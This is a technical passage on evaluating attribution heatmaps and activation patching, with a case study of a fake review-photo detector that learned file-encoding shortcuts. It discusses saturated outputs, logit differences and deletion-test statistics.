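| VGG-16, CAM | 45.36 → 37.20 | 31.45 → 43.58 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 → 35.66 | 56.10 → 9.96 |
| VGG-16, Layer-CAM | 37.19 → 41.58 | 47.51 → 10.51 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 → 13.86 | 48.86 → 3.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 → 19.07 | 29.53 → 3.66 |

The new head reduced the average drop in 17 of 20 cases, across all ten combinations and both collections. CAM on VGG-16 got 12 points worse on cars, although Oh and Noh write that the gains come without trade-offs. Results for finding whole objects in ImageNet photographs were also mixed. The share of images with both the right class and a well-placed box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but fell by just under one point for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

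The large gains do not prove that the shift had spoiled the original maps, for two reasons. First, the new heatmaps tend to cover more of the object, which can itself lower the average drop. A heatmap that is bright everywhere leaves the photograph intact and has an average drop of zero. Second, and more importantly, the new head did not make the decision. It uses the same features as the softmax head but has its own weights, so it may rely on different features. A moderator who wants to know why the softmax head chose "real" would get an explanation of a different classifier that shares most of its network.

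### Why this class rather than that one

Subtracting one logit from another requires no training. Any shared term cancels:

$$\big(z_a + t(x)\big) - \big(z_b + t(x)\big) = z_a - z_b = \ln \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The gradient of the logit difference $z_a - z_b$ is $\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b$, which doesn't shrink as $p_a$ approaches 1. The resulting map explains why the model favours class $a$ over the comparison class $b$. In the three-class example, patch 3 counts strongly against "real" when the comparison class is "edited" and not at all when it is "generated". Both maps are correct, so such a map means little unless its caption names the comparison class.

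For gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, the map for the difference of two logits equals the difference between their maps, provided both use the same baseline or fill values. A user who has saved both maps without rescaling them can therefore subtract one from the other without running the model again. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction also has to come before the ReLU.

For a two-way detector with a single logit, explaining that logit already explains a difference, since the logit is the log odds of one class against the other. If the detector has two logits and a softmax, the log odds are the difference between the logits, so explaining the "real" logit alone also includes the term that both logits share.

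### CASE and its test of class sensitivity

A heatmap for one class often looks much like the heatmap for another class in the same photograph. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested for this in *CASE*. They made heatmaps for a network's two highest-ranked classes, took the top 5% of pixels in each and measured how much the two sets overlapped. An attribution method passed on a network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those it classified correctly. The table shows the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

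| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM (weights features by masking the image) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Layer-CAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM (weights features by switching them off) | fail | pass | fail | fail |

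CASE, their own method, is a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It looks up the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class and averages the gradients of their logits. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for the target class and $\bar\gamma$ the average for the rivals, CASE removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the direction of $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \varepsilon} \, \bar\gamma$$

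The remainder supplies the weights for the heatmap, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Unlike subtracting the logits, CASE does not fully remove a term that all the logits share. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the rivals' average gradient is (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so CASE returns (1, 0) unchanged. If a shared term adds (1, 1) to every logit's gradient, the inputs become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and CASE returns (1.2, −0.6). Subtraction gives (1, −1) in both cases.

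The pass on DenseNet depended on the layer. When Williamson and colleagues used the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They think the convolution produces more class-specific maps because fewer than 20 of its channels are active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But that convolution has only 32 channels, because DenseNet adds its features a few at a time, so a map from it shows only a small part of what the classifier receives.

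The test measures whether a map separates two classes, so it is useful only to someone who wants that separation. Two maps of random noise would pass, because they would share only about 5% of their top pixels. A good method can fail, because the evidence for two similar bird species may come from the same bird, and the heatmaps of their individual logits should then overlap. Explaining a difference of two logits almost guarantees a pass, since the Grad-CAM maps of $z_a - z_b$ and $z_b - z_a$ are exact opposites before the ReLU and cannot share a positive pixel.

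Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed each method's top-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. CASE performed roughly as well as the other methods. On ResNet, the mean fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM. On VGG, it was 0.132 for CASE and significantly larger for Layer-CAM, at 0.154. They say Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but they report a mean fall of only 0.102 for it. Because they measured changes in probability, output saturation can hide large shifts in the logits.

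### Measuring the parts of a language model

Researchers face the same choice when they attribute a language model's answer to components of the network instead of parts of the input. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activation with its value from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and see whether the output shifts towards "Paris". They can measure this shift as a change in the probability of "Paris" or in the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".

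Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that probability and logit difference can identify different components. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the correct name. Earlier work on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lower the correct name's score. Zhang and Nanda changed a name in the prompt, restored one head at a time, and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They flagged both harmful heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

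Scoring by probability can miss a harmful head because a probability cannot fall below zero. On the spoiled prompts the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was −0.027, which required a fall almost to zero, and the missed head scored −0.022.

The change in probability is a lopsided measure of a component's effect. Starting from a probability of 0.03, a component that lowers the log odds by 2 reduces the probability by 0.026, just short of the threshold. A component that raises the log odds by 2 increases the probability by 0.156, six times as much. Only the second would stand out, although the two are equally strong.

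Zhang and Nanda confirmed the explanation by changing the starting probability. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, the correct name had a starting probability of 0.13, and changes in probability revealed both harmful heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and changes in probability revealed neither head, though changes in the logit difference still revealed them. The same problem should arise near a probability of 1. If researchers start from an intact prompt with a probability of 0.97, removing a harmful component can raise it by at most 0.03.

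The choice of score also affected where a fact seemed to be stored. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward layers at different pieces of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". With swapped subjects, the total effect at the last piece was 4.33 times the effect at the middle pieces when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position had the larger effect depended on the measure.

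*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Both works favour the logit difference for exploring a model. Zhang and Nanda also apply the shared-term argument to language models. A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no role in choosing between Mary and John, but it would score highly on Mary's logit alone. Its effect cancels out in the logit difference.

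The difference of logits requires a sensible wrong answer for comparison, though. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when a prompt has several plausible continuations, the result depends on which one the researcher subtracts. They used the negative log-probability of the correct next word instead.

### When attention itself is saturated

A better output score cannot help when the flat curve is inside the network. Each attention head in a language model compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. A softmax then turns these comparison scores into a weight for each earlier word, with the weights adding up to 1. If one word gets nearly all the weight, small changes in its key or in the query have almost no effect on the weights.

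This matters because exact patching is slow. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation $n$ by the gradient of the output measure $L$:

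$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{patched}} - n_{\text{original}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

The gradient estimate fails when the original activation lies on a plateau and the patched one does not. When only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid of that key's score. Suppose the score, measured relative to the other words, is 8 and patching lowers it to −4. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.018, a change of 0.98, but the gradient at 8 predicts a fall of only 0.004. This local saturation makes the component look unimportant whether $L$ is a probability or a logit difference.

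Kramár and colleagues correct the problem by calculating the first step exactly. They insert the patched key or query, recompute the attention weights $a$, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}}(n) = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{original}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

In the example, the corrected estimate uses the true change of 0.98. Making this correction for every key and query takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

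Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia, a family of open language models. In one test, they replaced activations from a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with activations from a prompt about Beijing and China. They patched every query, key, value and head output in the 12-billion-parameter model to find the true effects, then compared the resulting ranking with the estimated one. Ordinary attribution patching had ranked many important keys and queries far down the list, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The correction moved most of them up. For attention, their plots show a large improvement in both the ranks and the computing time needed to find the most important components.

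The ordinary method also missed some components for another reason. A component can raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer, and a small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look negligible. To find these components, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. This found some of the most important neurons that the ordinary method had missed, but it takes many more backward passes. They recommend it mainly for a single pair of prompts, since such cancellations are less of a problem when averaging over many prompts. They also patch random groups of the low-ranked components to set a statistical limit on how large an effect they could still have missed.

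### Relevance patching

The more recent *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, using special rules for the parts of a language model. For example, a normalisation layer divides its input by a measure of the input's spread, and *RelP* treats that divisor as a constant.

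They compared the ordinary gradient estimates and the new estimates with activation patching on 100 prompts from the John-and-Mary task, using the logit difference as the score. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for the new estimates. The new estimates were also closer to the true effects in the other seven models, which included versions of Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Because the score was already a logit difference, the near-zero correlation for ordinary gradients must have come from nonlinear functions inside the network.

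The gains for attention were smaller. The attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, so no credit flows back through them to the keys and queries. A component that works only by changing where a head attends would get no credit, however strongly it affected the answer. Relevance patching therefore addresses a different failure from the one Kramár and colleagues correct, and studying saturated attention still requires recomputing the weights.

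### What a different score leaves unchanged

In the three-class example, the difference between the logits of "real" and "edited" is

$$z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{edited}} = 10 + 3x_1 - 3x_3.$$

The difference of logits has no flat curve and no shared term, and its map, (3, 0, −3), correctly describes both patches that matter. But the constant determines the verdict, as it does in the four-patch detector. The difference is 10 with all the patches present and 10 with none. Its smallest value for any combination of patches is 7, which still makes "real" about 1,100 times as likely as "edited".

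Comparing "edited" with a different class does not help either. A user could explain why the detector gives "edited" a higher logit than "generated" and get a clear map, with a score of 3 for patch 3, but the two classes together have a probability of about 0.00005. The difference of logits shows which patches raise "edited" relative to "generated", but none of them can raise it enough to change the predicted class.

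## A photograph detector that calls 96 of 100 edited images real

In the toy detectors, the constant that determines the output is visible in the formula, but Kuturin and colleagues had to find out why a trained detector kept outputting "real". Because they had built it themselves, they could change its training data and repeat the same attribution tests. Their July 2026 preprint concerns marketplace review photographs, which image generators have made very cheap to forge.

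### The corpus and the detector

Of the corpus's 186,527 images, 169,751 are real photographs from public reviews on a single marketplace and 16,776 are synthetic. To make each synthetic image, a program gave one of ten image generators a real review photograph as a reference and a prompt that set details such as lighting and viewpoint. Some prompts also added a crack or stain to the product. The team put all images of each product in either the training data or the test data, so the detector could not score well by memorizing products.

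Most of the detector is Perception Encoder, an existing vision network that turns a photograph into a list of features. The team froze its weights and trained only a small head with two hidden layers, which turns the features into a single logit that is positive when the detector classifies the photograph as fake. In both detectors compared below, the head also receives 44 measurements of the photograph's frequency spectrum and fine-grained noise.

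Only 9% of the images are synthetic, so a detector that labeled every image "real" would be 91% accurate. Kuturin and colleagues therefore report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.09 for a random one on this dataset.

### A shortcut in the file format

Their first model reached a PR-AUC of 0.9999, mostly by recognising file formats. The marketplace had stored every real photograph as WebP, while the synthetic images were JPEGs. When the team converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Five public detectors' scores changed by at most 0.07 under the same conversion, but they started between 0.10 and 0.30 and so had little room to fall.

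Other collections have the same flaw. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes one in which all the real faces share one JPEG quantisation table (the numbers that set how coarsely JPEG rounds an image) and all the synthetic faces share another. A program could separate the two classes by reading only the file headers. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the real images come from JPEG files and the synthetic ones are PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detection method appeared to improve on GenImage under heavy compression, but that the apparent improvement was half as large when all the images were first encoded the same way.

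Kuturin and colleagues tried the obvious repair. They re-encoded the synthetic images as WebP, left the real ones as they were, and trained the head again. Below, this is the one-sided detector, because only one class received the new encoding. It scored 0.9976 on test images prepared the same way. On synthetic files in their native format, as users would upload them, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. A probability of 0.0004 corresponds to log odds of about −7.8, close to the constant in the four-patch detector. (The team calibrated its probabilities after training, so the raw logits may differ.)

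A hand check of a few dozen files revealed the fault. The one-sided detector flagged none of 15 real photographs kept as the marketplace had stored them. But it labelled every file from the team's own re-encoder "fake", including real photographs. In training, only synthetic images had been re-encoded, so the detector had learned to use the re-encoder's traces as a new shortcut.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) produced the same fault deliberately. They trained small classifiers on 800 real and 800 generated images and varied which class they compressed. When they compressed only the generated training images, compressing a test image raised its probability of "fake" on average by 0.62 if it was real and by 0.25 if it was generated. When they compressed only the real training images, compressing a test image lowered that probability by 0.49 if it was real and by 0.57 if it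 was generated. When they randomly compressed training images from both classes, the probability changed by less than 0.08. They also tested six published detectors and found none completely free of such biases.

### The deletion test on the one-sided detector

The team tested maps of the one-sided detector on 100 photographs in which an editing tool had inserted an object or repainted an area, and on 60 fully synthetic images. The detector called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real.

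For each map, a program blurs the photograph in six steps, starting with the areas the map ranks highest, until the whole picture is blurred. The map's advantage on that photograph is its AOPC, computed from the raw logit, minus the AOPC of a random map. A map passes only if the 95% interval for its average advantage lies entirely above zero. The interval comes from resampling the photographs 2,000 times.

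No map passed on the edited photographs. Attention rollout had the highest average, +0.24, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.56. This method multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the encoder's output.

On the synthetic images, two of thirteen maps passed, SmoothGrad and pooling decomposition. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had an average score of +0.14, with an interval from just above 0 to +0.26. Pooling decomposition, the team's own method, splits the encoder's last step, a weighted sum over patches, into one contribution per patch. Its average was +0.24, with an interval from +0.01 to +0.51. Occlusion had a slightly higher average, +0.25, but its interval began at −0.04.

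Kuturin and colleagues point out that two passes in 26 uncorrected tests is about what chance would produce. If the tests were independent and every map were worthless, two or more passes would occur about one time in seven, so the two passes are weak evidence that any map worked on this detector.

### The same test after identical encoding

For the second repair, the team gave both classes the same final encoding by shrinking each image to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saving it as WebP at the same quality setting. They then trained a new head of the same design on the same frozen encoder. The resulting model, called the matched detector, flagged 75 of the 200 edited photographs in its test.

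Twelve of the seventeen maps now passed on the edited photographs, and eight passed on a set of 60 synthetic images. The table shows the average advantage over the random map on edited photographs, with 95% intervals.

| Map | One-sided detector, 100 photographs | Matched detector, 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | −0.06 [−0.47, +0.32] | +0.177 [+0.148, +0.208] |
| Occlusion | −0.18 [−0.57, +0.23] | +0.176 [+0.139, +0.220] |
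| Attention rollout | +0.24 [−0.04, +0.56] | +0.159 [+0.126, +0.197] |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 [−0.36, +0.16] | +0.128 [+0.093, +0.176] |
| Integrated gradients | −0.06 [−0.27, +0.13] | +0.119 [+0.088, +0.158] |
| Layer-CAM | −0.10 [−0.47, +0.21] | +0.025 [−0.007, +0.074] |
| Grad-CAM | −0.17 [−0.59, +0.13] | +0.006 [−0.034, +0.053] |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.16 [−0.54, +0.12] | −0.002 [−0.027, +0.036] |
| Centred blob (control) | +0.03 [−0.50, +0.55] | +0.037 [−0.055, +0.098] |
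| Image edges (control) | +0.22 [−0.08, +0.61] | +0.015 [−0.009, +0.040] |

On the synthetic images, occlusion led with +0.113 [+0.062, +0.155], followed by RISE with +0.106 [+0.071, +0.148].

Chance can't account for twelve passes, since seventeen worthless maps would produce fewer than one on average. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the calculation treats the edited photographs as independent even though several can share a background. In a separate set of measurements, grouping the photographs by scene widened the team's intervals by 5% to 64%. If every interval here grew by 64% around its average, all twelve maps would still pass, though one would barely do so.

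Grad-CAM and its two variants failed on both kinds of image. On the synthetic images, Grad-CAM did significantly worse than the random map, at −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011]. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but Perception Encoder is a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches. Kuturin and colleagues note that the choice of layer and normalisation can change such a map completely, so the failure may be partly due to how Grad-CAM was adapted to the transformer.

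Attention rollout is the most informative row in the table because it uses only the encoder, which is frozen and identical in the two detectors. It therefore gives a photograph the same map in both. These maps were indistinguishable from noise with one head but passed comfortably with the other. The change must come from how the detectors respond to deletion, or from differences between the two samples of photographs.

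Passing this test doesn't show that a map explains the head's decision. Attention rollout ignores the head, so it cannot explain why the head called a photograph real, yet it has the third-highest advantage. It may find areas that influence almost any head on this encoder.

### Does saturation explain the first result?

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the first test failed because it measured maps of a saturated output, by which they mean a nearly constant negative logit. Changing the detector produced good evidence for part of this. Of the eleven methods tested in both runs, not counting the controls, none passed on edited photographs with the one-sided detector and eight passed with the matched one. The encoder, the head's design and the deletion procedure stayed the same, so the methods did not cause the failure.

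However, the deletion test can still work when the verdict is constant. The four-patch detector, with a logit of $-8 + 2x_1 + x_2$, answers "real" in all sixteen cases. Removing its patches in the correct order lowers the logit by a cumulative 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the AOPC is 2.75. A random order lowers it by 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 on average, for an AOPC of 1.875. The correct map still scores higher because the −8 cancels in the logit difference.

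The 96 "real" verdicts therefore show only that the logit was negative on those photographs. It could still have varied between −2 and −12 as the blur spread. The matched detector also called 125 of its 200 edited photographs real, and twelve maps passed on that set. Splitting the results by verdict would be a more direct test. If the maps also beat the random map on those 125 photographs alone, a "real" verdict would not be what prevents a map from passing.

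A near-constant "real" verdict also cannot explain the results on the synthetic images. Kuturin and colleagues write that the one-sided detector does flag these images, yet only two of thirteen maps passed. The logit might instead have been flat at the positive end, but that would need to be measured separately.

Evidence can also be spread so evenly that no ranking is better than another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four inputs. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all inputs are present, and the correct map is known exactly for each. The correct map scores an AOPC of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second. A random order averages 0.625 on either, so the correct map gains 0.125 over random on the first and 0.275 on the second, and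 it would gain nothing if all four weights were equal.

Reliance on compression traces can explain at most part of the one-sided detector's behavior. Compression leaves traces all over a photograph, so a detector that relies on them could behave like the model with equal weights. But if every order of deletion moved the logit equally, the advantages would all be close to zero and their intervals narrow, and this detector's intervals are very wide.

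Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare AOPC scores across models without first finding the best and worst possible scores on each. In their tests on text classifiers, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The comparison with a random map is safer because both maps are scored on the same detector, but the limits still determine how far a good map can outscore a random one. Estimating the limits takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, where $N$ is the number of parts in the input and $B$ is the number of orders the search keeps at each step. With $B = 5$, that is about 11,500 runs for a photograph divided into 48 regions and 1.7 million for the encoder's grid of 576 patches.

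### Wide intervals and small denominators

The two tests differ most in precision. The interval for the centred blob narrowed almost sevenfold, from [−0.50, +0.55] to [−0.055, +0.098]. Doubling the number of photographs should narrow an interval by a factor of about 1.4. The next table gives the full width of each interval.

| Map | Edited, one-sided (100) | Edited, matched (200) | Synthetic, one-sided (60) | Synthetic, matched (60) |
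|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 1.05 | 0.153 | 0.44 | 0.118 |
| Image edges | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.32 | 0.090 |
| Occlusion | 0.80 | 0.081 | 0.55 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.060 | 0.43 | 0.077 |
| Attention rollout | 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.070 | 0.42 | 0.044 |

Both tests used 60 synthetic images, but the intervals for those images still narrowed by a factor of 3.6 to 9.5. Occlusion's average advantage on them fell from +0.25 with the one-sided detector to +0.113 with the matched one, and that of integrated gradients fell from +0.19 to +0.069. On these images, the maps had a larger average advantage in the first test but failed it because their results were so noisy.

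A likely cause is the way the scores are normalised. Kuturin and colleagues normalise each photograph's scores using its logits when unaltered and when completely blurred. The difference between them is the photograph's contrast. If the program divides by it, a small contrast magnifies every disturbance. Suppose the visible seams around blurred patches shift the logit by 0.05, whatever the patches contain. This adds 0.017 to the score when the contrast is 3, but 0.5 when it is 0.1. A few photographs with such small contrasts can widen the interval for the whole set.

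This is an inference, because the published averages do not show how many photographs had a small contrast. The team flags photographs with a degenerate contrast so that they don't inflate the averages, but a photograph just above the cutoff would still count. Reporting the contrasts, the median advantage and the raw drops in the logit would show whether the inference is correct.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports the same problem with normalised scores. It also scales its deletion curve between the full image and the fully removed one, and the result exceeds 1 when masking raises the model's score.

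In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested attribution maps of a pedestrian detector on 600 detections. Without dividing by the initial response, the deletion score mostly followed the strength of the detection (rank correlation 0.70 to 0.82). Dividing by the response made the score unstable when the response was weak. Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar strength. Grouping photographs by contrast could work the same way here.

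A minimum contrast prevents extreme values, but it can exclude most of the data. *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) compared six models that judge whether a driver's eyes are open. It calculated the normalised insertion score, which is measured by restoring pixels instead of removing them, only when the scores for the image and the baseline differed by at least 0.05. Only 17.6% of the images met this condition for one model, compared with 88.6% for another.

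If small contrasts are the cause, Kuturin and colleagues are partly right that a flat logit spoiled the first test. But the relevant measure would be how far the logit moves when the whole photograph is blurred, which can be small or large whichever label the detector gives.

### Replacing blur with the average colour

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted area. Kuturin and colleagues normally blurred it, which may favour occlusion because occlusion builds its maps by blurring patches. To check for this, they repeated part of the test on the one-sided detector, filling deleted areas with the mean value of each colour channel.

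The check focused on three methods that use irregular regions of similar pixels instead of square patches. The single-region method blurs one region at a time. The compact-region method searches for the smallest connected region whose removal still changes the score substantially. The ensemble combines the maps from these two methods with a map of patches whose features are unusual for the photograph. The table gives the average advantage over a random map.

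| Map | Blur, 368 photographs | Channel mean, 120 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Single region | −0.755 [−2.590, +0.423] | +2.359 [−0.154, +6.561] |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 [−2.932, +0.566] | +1.798 [−0.464, +5.421] |
| Compact region | −1.055 [−3.733, +0.674] | +0.781 [−0.30, +2.27] |
| Centred blob | −0.761 | +1.412 [−0.250, +3.849] |
| Image edges | +0.204 [−0.103, +0.592] | −0.659 [−2.89, +0.74] |

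Every average changed sign, but every interval includes zero, so neither replacement showed that a map was better or worse than random. The different samples do not explain the reversal, because the region methods' averages under blur were also negative on the 120 photographs used for the second column.

A few photographs dominate these averages. With channel-mean replacement, the single-region method had an average advantage of +2.359 but a median of −0.077, and it beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs. Its average lead over occlusion was 1.360, and one photograph accounted for two thirds of the total. If that comparison covered all 120 photographs, the lead on that one was about 109, which is hard to explain unless the program divided by a contrast very close to zero.

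A small contrast could also explain why all the signs changed together. Suppose a photograph has a logit of −8, and deleting the areas a map ranks highest lowers it to −8.2. If blurring the whole photograph raises the logit to −7.9, the contrast is −0.1, and dividing the drop of 0.2 by this contrast gives a score of −2. If filling the photograph with its average colours lowers the logit to −8.1, the contrast is +0.1 and the score is +2. A few photographs like this would reverse the averages for both the maps and the controls. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the program keeps the contrast's sign when dividing.

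Even with a large contrast, deletion scores are sensitive to what replaces the deleted content, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement. It also mentions a measure that avoids averaging, the size of the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. This measure may be undefined for a near-constant decision, because there may be no such deletion.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* warns that a deletion test can reward the shape of the deleted area rather than its content. A random map deletes scattered patches, while a region method deletes connected areas, so shape alone could explain a difference between them. The centred blob also deletes a connected area, but on synthetic images with the matched detector it did worse than the random map, at −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002].

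*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) criticizes the usual tests for counting any change of prediction, even one that occurs only because the altered image looks unnatural. Its test measures the change towards one specific, plausible class. A generative model can keep the altered image natural by repainting the deleted area, but Kuturin and colleagues could not use this method because repainting would add the traces their detector looks for.

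They did not repeat the channel-mean check on the matched detector. Their rule requires a map to beat the control under more than one kind of replacement, so the twelve passes on edited photographs are provisional.

### What explained the verdicts

The team found the cause of the "real" verdicts by changing the files and the training data. In one experiment, they scored 1,500 real photographs and 1,500 synthetic images, each under eight encoding histories, including JPEG at two quality levels, WebP, and JPEG followed by WebP. One version, a lossless copy, gave the same scores as the original, as expected.

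| | One-sided detector | Matched detector |
|---|---|---|
| Median range of an image's probability of "fake" | 0.9988 | 0.0001 |
| Images whose verdict changed under some encoding | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Synthetic images whose verdict changed | 97.5% | 59.1% |

The one-sided detector usually called native synthetic files "real", but saving almost any of them differently could reverse the verdict. Whether a decision counts as near-constant therefore depends on which changes an evaluator tries. The maps compared versions of a photograph with different areas blurred or masked, and no patch of a heatmap can represent the whole file's encoding history.

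The team's first version of the second repair gave both classes the same final encoding and dropped the 44 extra measurements. Together, these changes raised the PR-AUC on native files from 0.673 to 0.854 and the share of synthetic files caught from 24.7% to 68.6%, while false alarms on real photographs rose from 0.15% to 0.76%. To separate the effects, the team retrained the detector with all four combinations of the two changes, using three random seeds for each. Identical encoding raised the PR-AUC by 0.176 ± 0.009, and the team credits it with the whole gain. They kept the extra measurements in the matched detector.

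The re-encoding experiment did not use the edited photographs, so the evidence about them comes from retraining. Of the 368 edited photographs, the one-sided detector flagged about 20 and the matched detector flagged 142. The two detectors use the same encoder, head design and extra measurements, but the team encoded their training images differently. Identical encoding therefore removed much of the bias towards "real", although the matched detector still missed more than 60% of the edits.

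It is not surprising that the heatmaps gave no warning. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading cues planted in the data, then tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to a user who didn't know about it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a misleading cue when it did not. Compression history is just as hard to see, and someone looking at a heatmap of a review photograph would have little reason to think of it.

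Some traces of the files' earlier processing survived identical encoding. A head trained on the 44 measurements alone still separated real from synthetic images with a PR-AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. When the team assigned each file's final format at random, the PR-AUC fell to 0.59. Omitting these measurements from the matched detector lowers its PR-AUC by only 0.0009 in the same experiment, but its encoder processes the same pixels and may pick up similar traces. Re-encoding also still changed the detector's classification of more than half of the synthetic images.

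## How relevance mass disappears or misleads

Relevance mass evaluates a heatmap of an edited photograph by the share of its positive relevance that falls inside the edited region. Multiplying every score in the map by the same positive number leaves this share unchanged, so the factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks a gradient map on the probability scale, has no effect until the scores round to zero. Adding the same number to every score can push the whole map below zero, which leaves no positive relevance to measure.

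### Empty maps from RISE

When no relevance score in a map is above zero, relevance mass is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Kuturin and colleagues found this with RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output. On the one-sided detector, RISE returned a valid map for each of the 100 edited photographs, but only 4 maps had any positive relevance. The other 96 were for exactly the photographs that the detector called real. Kuturin and colleagues explain that when the output is negative on an image, no mask raises the evidence, so the map has no positive part to localise.

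The matched detector flagged 75 of 200 edited photographs as fake, but only 5 RISE maps had positive relevance, so at least 70 of the flagged photographs had no positive relevance in their maps. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that saturation explains only part of this mismatch.

The four-patch detector, whose logit is $-8 + 2x_1 + x_2$, suggests another factor. (The following derivation is not from the paper.) Suppose RISE keeps each patch with probability one half and uses so many masks that sampling error disappears. A patch's score is then the average logit of the masked copies that keep it. For patch 1 this is −8 + 2 + 0.5 = −5.5, because half of those copies also keep patch 2. The average over all copies is −6.5.

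| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE score | −5.5 | −6 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| RISE score minus the average logit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The map is empty, but it ranks the patches correctly. Subtracting the average logit recovers half of each patch's true weight. The same holds for any model. If $A$ is the average score with a part kept and $B$ the average with it removed, the overall average is $pA + (1-p)B$, and

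$$A - \big[pA + (1-p)B\big] = (1-p)(A - B).$$

The centred score is proportional to the average difference the part makes, and any constant in the model cancels.

The sign of an uncentred score depends on the detector's output for masked copies, which can differ from its output for the full photograph. Suppose a detector starts from a constant of −8 and adds 0.25 for each of 48 visible patches. The full photograph has a logit of 4, so the detector classifies it as fake with 98% probability. With half the patches hidden, the average logit is −2, and keeping any particular patch visible raises that average only to −1.875. The whole map is therefore negative even though the detector classifies the photograph as fake. This could account for many of the 70 photographs, but confirming it would require the logits of their masked copies.

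The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so its results support the idea that empty maps can hold a ranking. RISE had the highest average advantage on the matched detector's edited photographs, +0.177, even though 195 of the 200 maps were empty. If the empty maps had contributed nothing, the other five would have needed an average advantage of about 7, and the interval would have to be wider than +0.148 to +0.208.

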